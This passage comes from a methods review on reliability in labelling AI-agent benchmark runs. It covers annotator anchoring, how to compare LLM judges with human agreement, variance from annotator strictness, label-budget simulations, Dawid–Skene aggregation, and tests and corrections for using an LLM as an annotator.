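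The other explanation is anchoring, in which people move towards an answer because someone has shown it to them. A detailed verdict can sound authoritative, and agreeing takes less effort than checking dozens of screenshots again.

Nearly all changes would go towards the verifier whether annotators were deferring to it or noticing evidence they had missed, because an annotator who already agrees with the verifier has little reason to change. Annotators did not always defer, since their final labels still differed from the verifier's on 10 runs, down from 22. But if they had all noticed the same missed evidence, they should also have agreed more with one another, and their raw agreement rose only slightly. Kappa fell because successes had become rarer.

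An experiment could separate the two effects. After annotators give their first label, researchers would randomly vary what they see next:

| What annotators see next | Expected result if they correct mistakes | Expected result if they anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The same run again | Few changes | Few changes |
| The relevant screenshot, but no verdict | Many changes | Few changes |
| A correct verdict with reasons | Many changes | Many changes |
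| A deliberately wrong verdict with plausible reasons | Few changes | Many changes |

The wrong verdicts are the most informative because they help distinguish anchoring from correction. If annotators adopted 30% of the correct verdicts they had initially disagreed with and 25% of the wrong ones, most of the effect would be anchoring. If they still adopted 30% of the correct ones but only 2% of the wrong ones, it would mostly be correction. The correct verdict on each run should depend on checkable facts, such as whether a cheaper car was on the screen, so that researchers know which verdicts are wrong.

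Rosset and colleagues could also run an easier test on their existing data. New annotators would see the relevant screenshots, but not the verdict, and then judge the runs behind the 34 label changes, mixed with other runs. If their judgements mostly matched the revised labels, the changes were probably corrections.

Even the first round was not fully independent of the verifier, because annotators saw the list of requirements it had generated for each task, though not its scores. If the list left out a requirement, both the verifier and the annotators could miss it.

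### Agreeing with people as well as people do

Many papers argue that an LLM judge's labels are as good as a person's because the judge agrees with people at least as much as people agree with one another. For example, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had two LLM judges score the reasoning and answers of language models on 20 safety principles. They compared the judges' scores with those of three people on 80 samples and reported that agreement between judges and people matched or exceeded agreement among the people.

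The argument is partly right. If people agree with each other on only 80% of runs, it is unreasonable to demand that a judge agree with each of them on 95%. Human agreement is a realistic standard, but only if researchers measure agreement between people in the same way as agreement between the judge and people.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, because its kappa of 0.58 is close to the human range of 0.53 to 0.57. But the 0.58 comes from labels that annotators gave *after* seeing the verifier's verdict. On the labels they gave before, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the annotators' 0.57. If the annotators were correcting real mistakes when they changed their labels, the later labels are more accurate and the verifier is better than 0.39 suggests. Even so, the later labels are not independent evidence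 that the verifier is right.

A subtler mismatch arises when researchers compare the judge with a majority vote but compare people in pairs. In the earlier example, three annotators are each right on 90% of runs and their majority is right on 97%, but any two of them agree on only 82%. A judge that is right on only 84% of runs would match the majority on 82%, so it would seem to equal human agreement while making 60% more errors than a person. The fair comparison is with a fourth, equally accurate annotator, who would match the majority on 88% of runs.

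INFUSE's panel of three models does well on this stricter test. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.918, compared with 0.851 between individual people. If the annotators' errors were independent, a fourth annotator of the same quality would also reach about 0.92 with the consensus, so the panel was about as good as one more person.

Even when the comparison is fair, the human standard may be too low. In CUAVerifierBench, people also scored how well each agent had carried out its task, regardless of the outcome. Kappa between annotators ranged from 0.36 to 0.45, and the verifier's kappa was 0.43. The verifier matched the human level, but at that level two people often disagree about whether an agent worked well.

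People and judges may also share a bias, in which case scoring judges by their agreement with people can reward them for repeating people's mistakes. The annotator who trusted the Porsche search described a pattern of such mistakes, having at first given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. A judge with the same weakness would match this annotator's first labels better than a judge that noticed the cheaper car.

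Finally, high overall agreement can hide failures on rare cases. When 2% of actions are unsafe, the two people from the earlier example, who are each right 95% of the time, agree on 90.5% of actions. A judge that calls every action safe agrees with each of them on 93.2%, which is higher than their agreement with each other, even though it detects no unsafe actions. Something similar happened in practice when the τ²-bench judge passed all 11 forbidden changes.

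Majority votes remove individual noise to the extent that annotators' errors are independent. To that extent, defenders of the argument can reply that matching the consensus of several careful people is a harder test for a judge than matching one person. But the formula for the effective number applies to people too, so three annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5 independent annotators.

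A majority vote may remove real disagreement as well as noise, for example when annotators read an ambiguous policy differently. A judge can agree with the majority in such cases without being more accurate than the outvoted annotator.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish annotator mistakes from ambiguous policies and differing values. For each annotator, a small, readable model is trained to predict their labels from the concepts in a text, such as weapons or drugs. For LLM annotators, these models predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly. Researchers could use the same method to compare a judge with people. If people call a run unsafe because the agent moved money without permission, and the judge does so because the conversation contains the word "fraud", the two may agree on most of a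 benchmark and then disagree when the wording changes. The method has so far been tested on prompts and chatbot answers, and agent runs would need different concepts, including the agent's actions and permissions.

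## How many annotators and how many items

A team that can afford 3,000 labels could have three people all read the same 1,000 runs, or thirty people all read the same 100. The first plan covers ten times as many runs but can give a much less precise score, because annotators differ in strictness and reading more runs does not remove those differences.

### The variance of a score

Suppose K annotators each label the same N runs "unsafe" (1) or "safe" (0), and the benchmark's score is the average of all the labels. Annotator j's label for run i is the sum of four parts:

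xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

- μ is the average label over all the runs and annotators that the benchmark's claim covers.
- aᵢ is the difference between run i and the average run, as annotators in general see it.
- bⱼ is annotator j's strictness, or how much more often than average this person says "unsafe".
- eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as a slip or an unusual reaction to one run.

The score is therefore μ plus the average of N values of a, the average of K values of b, and the average of NK values of e. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so

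variance of score = item variance / N + annotator variance / K + residual variance / (NK)

More runs shrink the first and last terms. The middle term does not depend on N, because the same K people label every additional run with the same strictness.

If the rates at which annotators label runs "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average rate of three annotators has a standard deviation of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 11 points, and labelling more runs does not reduce it. With thirty annotators, the margin is about 3.6 points.

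The table shows the full margin for a hypothetical benchmark on which 30% of labels are "unsafe". The variance of a single label is then 0.21, of which 0.12 comes from the items, 0.01 from the annotators and 0.08 from the residual.

| Annotators | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±21.5 points | ±19.8 | ±19.6 |
| 3 | ±13.6 | ±11.6 | ±11.3 |
| 10 | ±9.4 | ±6.6 | ±6.2 |
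| 30 | ±7.7 | ±4.2 | ±3.6 |

Differences in annotators' strictness account for less than 5% of the variance of a single label, but they cause nearly all the uncertainty when three people each label 1,000 runs. Having thirty people each label 100 runs produces the same number of labels and reduces the margin of error from 11.6 points to 7.7.

The middle term depends on the number of annotators, not the number of labels per run. If thirty annotators each label an equal, random share of the 1,000 runs, with three labels per run, the margin falls to about 4.3 points for the same total of 3,000 labels.

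The formula assumes that annotators' strictness is independent. Any leniency they all share, like errors shared by LLM judges, stays in the score no matter how large K is.

The middle term also depends on the claim, and it disappears if the claim is only that these three people judged 30% of the runs unsafe. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains this dependence using generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that splits score variance in this way. In its simulated example, three language models rate texts by language learners. The reliability of the ranking is 0.93 if the three models stand for all capable models, and 0.98 if the claim concerns only those three.

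### How much annotators differ in strictness

A standard deviation of 10 percentage points between annotators is plausible. In the second round of the τ²-bench study, the two annotators marked policy violations in 17% and 31% of the same 120 runs, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. However, two people are far too few for a dependable estimate.

Differences in strictness also affected scores in *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), which analysed 2,611 recordings of a real agent conducting job interviews by video. Three reviewers had scored the recordings on matters such as interruptions, delays and sound quality. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, which would have lowered the average by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusted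 for reviewer, the agent's scores improved by 0.53 between March and August, but much of this improvement was not visible in the raw scores. The reviewers differed even though the scoring form had them check for fairly concrete faults, so a detailed guideline does not necessarily remove differences in strictness.

In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, differences in how strictly practitioners rated accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in their ratings, several times the share in the invented example.

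Three annotators are too few to estimate annotator variance well. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The margin of 11 points above assumes that researchers know the standard deviation. If they estimate it as 10 points from the three annotators, the correct multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the margin grows to about 25 points.

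### Comparing two agents

Many benchmarks are used mainly to rank agents. If the same people label both agents' runs, a strict annotator lowers both scores equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. If three people label agent A and three others label agent B, any difference in strictness between the two groups becomes part of the gap. When annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap then has a margin of error of about 16 points, even with unlimited runs.

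Having the same annotators rate both agents does not cancel out an annotator's preference for one of them. Suppose one annotator likes agent A's brief messages, while another prefers agent B's long explanations. A leads by five points on average, but the lead varies between annotators with a standard deviation of six points. With three annotators, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 6/√3, or 6.8 points, so the lead could be due to the choice of annotators. More runs would not help, because these preferences apply to every run.

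In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark and found an extreme case. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The speakers' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. These differences in average cancel out when models are compared, but the speakers also differed in which models they preferred.

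A conventional test, which treats only the sentences as a sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample too, none of the 28 was significant. Leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last.

They calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that all the observed spread in the models' average scores reflects real differences. The standard deviation of those averages is 0.12 points, but the published variances imply that three annotators with such different preferences would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 even if all eight models were equally good. The ratings therefore provide no evidence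 of real differences between the models, and if there are none, no number of annotators would give a meaningful ranking.

The same limit applies to other parts of an evaluation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that each benchmark on the main leaderboard they analysed used only two or three scaffolds, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

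There is also evidence for spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses professional translators' ratings to simulate repeated studies, and measures how often a second study would preserve every significant difference found in the first. For a fixed number of ratings, one rating per document was better than two ratings on half as many documents. Having one translator rate all systems' versions of a document roughly doubled the probability of preserving every difference for English–German, compared with assigning the versions freely.

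This result is compatible with the formula. The second rating came from the same pool of six or seven translators, so it halved the number of documents without adding anyone to the pool. The translators were also trained experts, who may differ less than other annotators. Even so, pairs of translators who had rated the same documents did not fully agree on the order of the systems, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese.

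### The Google and RIT simulations

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) have studied the trade-off between items and annotators most directly. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the number of items N and labels per item K that best distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. No dataset has enough labels to try every combination, so they used a simulator:

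1. Fit a statistical distribution to a real dataset, so that the simulator can generate any number of items and labels.
2. Draw K human labels for each of N items.
3. Draw K responses per item for model A from the same distribution as the human labels, which makes A an ideal model.
4. Draw K responses per item for model B from a distorted version of that distribution. A number called ε sets the size of the distortion.
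5. Score both models against the human labels and record A's lead.
6. To represent the null hypothesis that the models are equally good, mix A's and B's responses, divide them at random into two new "models" and record the difference between those.
7. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of null differences at least as large as A's lead.

A really is better, so a design fails if its p-value stays above 0.05.

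The team fitted the simulator to four collections of short texts:

- **Toxicity:** 107,620 social media comments with labels from 17,280 people.
- **DICES:** the 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings discussed earlier.
- **D3code:** 4,554 texts with the offensiveness ratings by 4,309 people mentioned earlier.
- **Jobs:** 2,000 tweets about work, with five people answering three questions on each.

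The total number of labels, N × K, ranged from 100 to 50,000, and K ranged from 1 to 500.

The best K depended mainly on the scoring metric. *Majority-vote accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the most common human label. *Total variation* compares the full distributions of human and model labels. If 70% of human labels and 50% of the model's responses are "unsafe", the item's total variation is 0.2.

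The table gives the smallest total that reached significance at ε = 0.3 and the K with the lowest p-value at that total.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
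| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When the metric is accuracy, a fixed budget is usually better spent on more items than on more responses per item, because a majority vote can hide a model's faults. Suppose 80% of people call an item unsafe, but only 65% of model B's responses do. With 100 human and 100 model responses, the majority in both groups is almost always "unsafe", so B gets full credit despite the difference. With one human and one model response per item, B's errors show up more often, and the same budget covers 100 times as many items.

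Comparisons that use total variation benefit from more annotators per item, because one label gives almost no information about the distribution of human answers. With a single annotator, the estimated share of "unsafe" answers is either 0% or 100%, which cannot show whether the true share is 65% or 80%.

In Google's own account, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. This is a fair summary for scores based on label distributions, but for majority-vote accuracy, one or two labels per item worked best in four of the five rows above.

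Even for total variation, the best K depends on the aim. The high values of K in the table gave the lowest p-values, and so the clearest evidence that A is better. One to eight labels per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for the size of A's lead.

The totals also don't show how few items some of these designs contain. With 1,000 labels and 120 per item, the Toxicity design has about eight comments, and the last Jobs design has one tweet. This can work in the simulator because B's distortion is not confined to one kind of text. Real agents often fail on particular kinds of task, such as refunds that depend on an insurance policy, and a set of eight tasks could easily include none of those kinds.

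K counts the models' responses as well as the human labels, so part of the benefit of a high K comes from sampling each model more often. For an agent, 100 responses per item would mean running it 100 times on the same task.

### When 1,000 labels are enough

*Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for every dataset. An earlier paper by largely the same team, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), concluded that a test set might need 25,000 to 50,000 labels, and that a set of 1,000 items needs at least 25 annotators per item.

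The contrast is mainly due to the size of the difference between the models, which strongly affects the total in Homan and colleagues' results. Their simulator used numerical ratings, and the figures below are for mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean.

| Dataset | Labels at ε = 0.05 | Labels at ε = 0.1 | Labels at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
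| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| MultiDomain (offensive tweets) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

Halving the distortion multiplied the number of labels needed by four to eight. The *Forest vs Tree* figures above use ε = 0.3, a larger distortion than any in this table, but the two simulators apply ε differently, so the values are not directly comparable.

The 1,000-label finding also requires only that at least one of the four measures reach significance on each dataset. Accuracy needed 2,500 labels on Toxicity and D3code.

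Both papers can therefore be right. A thousand labels may be enough to detect a large difference if the researchers choose a sensitive measure, but they are unlikely to separate two leading agents that are almost equally good.

### Tracking each annotator

Both simulators draw the labels for each item independently, as if new people labelled every item. This is a flaw, because in real datasets the same people label many items. In the simulators, each person's strictness affects only one label, so it averages out over all NK labels, and the annotator term in the variance formula becomes the annotator variance divided by NK instead of K.

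In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels instead of fitting distributions. Every person in DICES rated every conversation, so the researchers could sample both conversations and people, then use each sampled person's actual ratings of all the sampled conversations. For comparison, they also drew new people for each conversation, as the earlier simulators in effect did.

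| DICES, ε = 0.3 | Total labels | Best K, new people for each item | Best K, same people throughout | p-value, new people | p-value, same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 5,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.019 | 0.045 |

Jensen–Shannon distance is another way to compare label distributions. Tracking annotators raised the best K from 40 to 100 for the two measures based on distributions, but not for accuracy. The researchers tested no K above 100, so the true optimum could be higher. The values are also approximate, because above 10 the researchers tried K only in steps of about 20, and each p-value came from 1,000 repetitions.

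With a smaller distortion (ε = 0.2), accuracy reached significance at 25,000 labels when each item had new annotators, but not even at 50,000 when the same annotators labelled every item. Ignoring who gave each label can therefore make a dataset's statistical power look far greater than it is.

In Toxicity, groups of people labelled batches of 20 comments. Accounting for these batches made the necessary total 2 to 5 times larger at ε = 0.3.

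The extension also weakens the advice to prefer more items over more annotators per item when measuring accuracy. Even with new annotators for each item, the best K for accuracy on DICES was 40 in the extension, compared with 1 in *Forest vs Tree*. On D3code it rose from 2 to 100, and on Toxicity it stayed at 1. The changes on DICES and D3code must come from other differences between the simulators, such as resampling real labels, so the best K depends on the simulator as well as the measure.

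### From short texts to agent runs

All these simulations use short texts, and most of their questions ask for opinions, such as whether a comment is toxic. A question in an agent benchmark may be factual, such as whether a booking still exists, and an annotator may have to read dozens of steps to answer it. These differences are a strong reason not to copy the recommended numbers.

Annotation time is part of the problem. People can label a tweet in seconds, but in OSReward three labels and their review took 43 minutes per run, or roughly 14 minutes per label. At that rate, 1,000 labels would take about 240 hours and 25,000 would take about 5,900.

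The number of annotators needed also depends on the type of question. If the record settles the answer, competent annotators should differ little in strictness. If their strictness has a standard deviation of two points, three annotators contribute a margin of only 2.3 points, and a benchmark of 100 runs gains more from adding runs than from adding annotators. If the question is how serious a side effect was, the annotator term could be as large as in the opinion datasets. A benchmark that asks both types of question may need one careful annotator for the first and a large pool for the second.

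The variance formula also applies to agent runs, because it does not depend on what people are labelling. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses the same kind of model for ratings of whole dialogues. But the three variances must be estimated from labels of agent runs, and a best K of 40 or 100 for chatbot conversations is weak evidence of how large they are.

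Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their simulator to complex outputs by leaving out the human reference labels and simulating only the ratings that each model's outputs receive. This is closer to how people judge trajectories, but they did not test it. *Forest vs Tree* also did not check its recommendations by collecting new labels, because that was beyond the study's budget.

Agents add another source of variance, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, differences between attempts at the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance on measures that an LLM judge scored, while changes in the judge's verdict accounted for 6% to 38%. Rerunning the agent was therefore usually more informative than rerunning the judge.

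But the second figure does not include differences in strictness between judges, because repeated ratings from one judge show only how much its own verdicts vary. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated ratings by one model with one prompt agreed closely, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. When other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable, a ranking based on a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74. Five ratings from the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

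## Study designs that make the findings more certain

Extra labels help only if they address the source of error that makes the result uncertain. For example, collecting a thousand more labels for one agent does not help measure the quality of another agent's labels. Each design below reduces a particular kind of error.

| Design | Error it reduces | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
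| Independent labels before discussion | Copying and anchoring | A second reading of each run | Assumptions the annotators share |
| An outside annotator | Authors' expectations | Recruitment and training | Gaps in the authors' guideline |
| Second labels on random runs from all agents and tasks | Agreement figures that hold for only one agent | 20% more readings for a 20% sample | Imprecise figures for each agent |
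| Extra labels on hard cases, with weights | Too few rare or disputed runs | Less precise overall averages | Errors in runs that looked easy |
| An agreement threshold set in advance | Standards chosen after seeing the results | Possible relabelling | A badly chosen threshold |
| Publication of individual labels | Disagreement hidden behind a final label | Consent and preparation | Errors in the labels themselves |
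| A program instead of a judgement | Differences between annotators | Writing and reviewing the answer key | Errors in the key |

### Independent and outside annotators

Annotators should label runs before discussing them and without seeing any other verdict. In the τ²-bench study, Im also hid which model had produced each run and which safeguards were active. Nguyen and colleagues used a program to check that no judge's verdict had leaked into INFUSE's labelling files.

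Independent annotators can still make the same mistake if the labelling page leaves out evidence they need. One of the safeguards in Im's study was a language model that reviewed changes before the agent made them. It repeatedly rejected a legitimate order change because it received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950. Im found a similar fault in the program that prepared runs for the human annotators, and fixed it before labelling began. Without that fix, both annotators might have agreed on a wrong label because neither could see the evidence.

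An outside annotator is less likely to share the authors' expectations. Im's second annotator was a colleague, so someone from another company would have been more independent. Even an outsider can miss things that the authors' guideline leaves out. To look for such gaps, the outsider could label a few runs using only the airline's policy before reading the guideline.

### Choosing which runs to label

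AgentRewardBench collected second labels only for one agent's runs on one of its five benchmarks. Spreading the same hundred or so labels at random over all 1,302 runs would have covered all four agents. The agreement rate for each agent would be imprecise, since 89% agreement on 25 runs has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but it could still reveal an agent whose runs are much harder to judge.

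A random sample contains few rare or disputed runs, so researchers often add more of them. To estimate a rate for the whole benchmark, they must then weight each run by one divided by its chance of selection.

In INFUSE, for example, the judges disagreed on about half of the 219 runs that people labelled, but on only 9.1% of the larger set. Suppose GPT-4o-mini was wrong on a third of the disputed runs and 2% of the rest. It would then be wrong on 18% of the labelled runs, close to the 17.5% that Nguyen and colleagues found, but on only 5% of all runs.

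Weighting makes some estimates less precise. In this example, each undisputed run counts about ten times as much as each disputed one. For a question unrelated to the judges' disagreement, the 219 runs would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 130 randomly chosen runs. Researchers need to record each run's chance of selection when they draw the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

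### Rules set in advance and published labels

A team that sees its agreement figures before deciding what level is acceptable can usually find a reason to accept them. Im planned the meeting to align criteria in advance but reports no numerical level of agreement that would trigger it. A firmer rule would name a measure, a level and a consequence. For example, a team could commit to not ranking agents on policy compliance if a second annotator confirms fewer than 70% of "violation" labels. In Im's second round, a second annotator confirmed 46%. The 70% threshold is still a judgement, but the team makes it before knowing which agent it would favour.

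If a team revises its guideline, it should test the new version on new runs, because annotators who relabel old runs may remember what they said about those runs in the meeting.

Im also published both annotators' original labels and the written reasons for every adjudicated label, so other researchers can replace the decisions they dispute and recompute the results.

### Programs instead of judgements

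When a program can check the answer to a question, such as whether a booking still exists, it is usually better than a person. A program can also restart an agent to measure its chance of success. But a program may measure something slightly different from what people were judging. In INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini marked 8,573 runs as compromised, but the scripts found no trace of the attack in 3,367 of them (39%). Using only the scripts would therefore exclude many unfinished attacks.

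For policy compliance, Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into its own check and setting aside the clauses that need interpretation. For example, a program can check whether a customer cancelled a booking "within a day" of purchase by comparing the two times, but only after the airline has decided what that phrase means.

### Five ways to combine the same labels

Suppose three annotators judge whether an airline's agent violated the refund policy in six runs. Annotator A has worked at a refund desk.

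| Run | A | B | C | Majority | Most severe | Adjudication | Dawid–Skene probability | Share saying "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancels a protected booking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99% | 3/3 |
| 2. Refunds without confirmation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 93% | 2/3 |
| 3. Skips the fare-class check | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 58% | 1/3 |
| 4. Refunds after 30 hours, "within a day" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% | 2/3 |
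| 5. Refunds after 3 hours | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 7% | 1/3 |
| 6. Refuses a late refund | No | No | No | No | No | No | 1% | 0/3 |
| **Violations** | | | | **3** | **5** | **4** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

A majority vote is easy to apply and removes many isolated mistakes, such as B misreading the date in run 5. But it also overrules A on run 3, even though only A knows about the fare-class check.

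Taking the most severe label suits screening, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI used this rule to screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified. The rule is a poor way to calculate a score because the score rises with the number of annotators. If each annotator independently flags 5% of compliant runs by mistake, the rule will flag 14% of them with three annotators and 40% with ten.

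During adjudication, annotators can consider each other's reasons. Annotator A points out the missing check in run 3, and annotator B admits the mistake in run 5. In run 4, the group settles on the stricter reading of "within a day", although the airline should make that decision.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error, without knowing the correct labels. It works in a loop:

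1. Start with the majority label for every run.
2. Compare each annotator with these labels to estimate their error rates.
3. Use the error rates to calculate the probability that each run is a violation.
4. Re-estimate the error rates from those probabilities, and repeat until the results settle.

Suppose the method has estimated from a large set of runs that 20% are violations. A catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs, while B and C each catch 50% and wrongly flag 10%. In run 3, only A says "violation". The model compares two products:

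- violation: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0450
- compliant: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324

The probability of a violation is 0.0450 / (0.0450 + 0.0324), or 58%. A's label outweighs the other two because A is more accurate. For the same reason, the model gives "compliant" the higher probability in run 4, although the disagreement there comes from the policy's wording and nobody made an error.

The model assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. If B and C always gave the same labels, the model could fit the data perfectly by treating both as infallible and attributing every disagreement to A. Its estimated labels would then include any mistake that B and C share.

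The model also needs at least three annotators. If the same three annotators label every item and there are two possible labels, there are eight possible patterns of labels, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, which are the violation rate and two error rates per annotator. It can usually estimate them, but no information is left to test its assumptions. With two annotators, there are three numbers for five unknowns, so the labels alone cannot determine the error rates.

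If researchers keep the label distribution, they don't have to pick a single label for run 4. But runs 3 and 5 then get the same value, one third, even though the lone label came from expertise in one run and a mistake in the other. Keeping the distribution works best when researchers have already removed clear mistakes and want to know how opinions differ.

### STABLEVAL's evidence on rankings

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Dawid–Skene model but keeps the probabilities instead of converting them into final labels, so Run 3 would count as 0.58 of a violation. This is meant to make rankings depend less on which annotators took part.

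Much of the evidence comes from simulations that vary the number of labels, the share of strict, lenient or hostile annotators, the number of hard items and the gaps between agents. STABLEVAL had lower score errors than majority vote in 17 of 24 settings, although Bonagiri and colleagues say that it did so consistently. It had higher errors in six, including the one with three labels per item, a common number in agent benchmarks. Ordinary Dawid–Skene labels had the lowest error in all 24 settings.

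The simulated gains in ranking stability are small. On a scale where 1 means the ranking never changes, majority vote scored 0.985 to 0.988, while STABLEVAL and ordinary Dawid–Skene both scored 0.989 to 0.992. These simulations give no evidence that keeping the probabilities makes rankings more stable than ordinary Dawid–Skene does.

The four real datasets contain chatbot answers, conversations and summaries, not tool-using agent runs:

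| Dataset | Annotators | Systems ranked | Variation in rank, majority vote | Variation in rank, STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Lower values are better. Only MT-Bench shows an improvement, and all three methods produced the same ranking there when they used every annotator. MSLR has 39 items and two annotators, too few to estimate the annotators' error rates well.

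A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. An alphabetical ranking of agents, for example, would stay the same whatever the labels were. STABLEVAL is worth trying when many annotators label the same items and often disagree, but no study has shown that it improves agent rankings when each run has three labels.

### Can an LLM replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares an LLM with individual people instead of with a majority vote. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test then proceeds as follows:

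1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the LLM or the omitted person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the LLM does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for its lower cost.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowdworkers, and its size can decide the result. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, an expert agrees with the other experts more closely than the LLM does on 20, the LLM agrees more closely on 12, and they tie on 68. The LLM is then at least as good on 80% of runs and the expert on 88%. With an allowance of 20, the LLM passes despite being eight points behind (p ≈ 0.02). If the figures were the same for all three experts,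 it would pass overall despite doing worse than each of them. With an allowance of 10, it would fail, because the eight-point gap is not significantly smaller than 10.

A pass therefore means that the LLM is good enough given its cost, not that it is as accurate as a person. It also means little if the human annotators were poor, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how much the annotators agreed with each other alongside the result.

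At least one LLM passed the test on nine of the ten datasets, but none of the ten contains agent runs. Results varied between questions about the same items. For images of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Similarly, an LLM that passes when judging whether an agent finished its task would need a separate test for judging whether the agent broke the policy.

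The original test requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.76, disagreement is 0.24 and alpha may fall by at most 0.024. About 100 items are often enough, although questions with only two labels need more.

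Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% with the best prompt for each. One image dataset also had independent correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine LLM set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate set-ups did.

A model can pass against a whole pool of annotators but fail against a group within it. On the DICES chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed overall, but only Gemma-3-12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure can mean the evidence was too weak to support a pass, so it does not prove that those models misrepresent the group. Human alpha in this dataset was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test.

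Neither test can detect errors that the LLM shares with the people.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers can also use a judge that fails these tests if they measure its error and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines many machine predictions with a smaller set of trusted labels, and makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions.

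Suppose an LLM judge calls 20% of 2,000 runs unsafe. On another 200 runs, chosen at random from the same source, people call 26% unsafe and the judge 21%. The judge is five points too low on these runs, so the corrected estimate is

20% + (26% − 21%) = 25%

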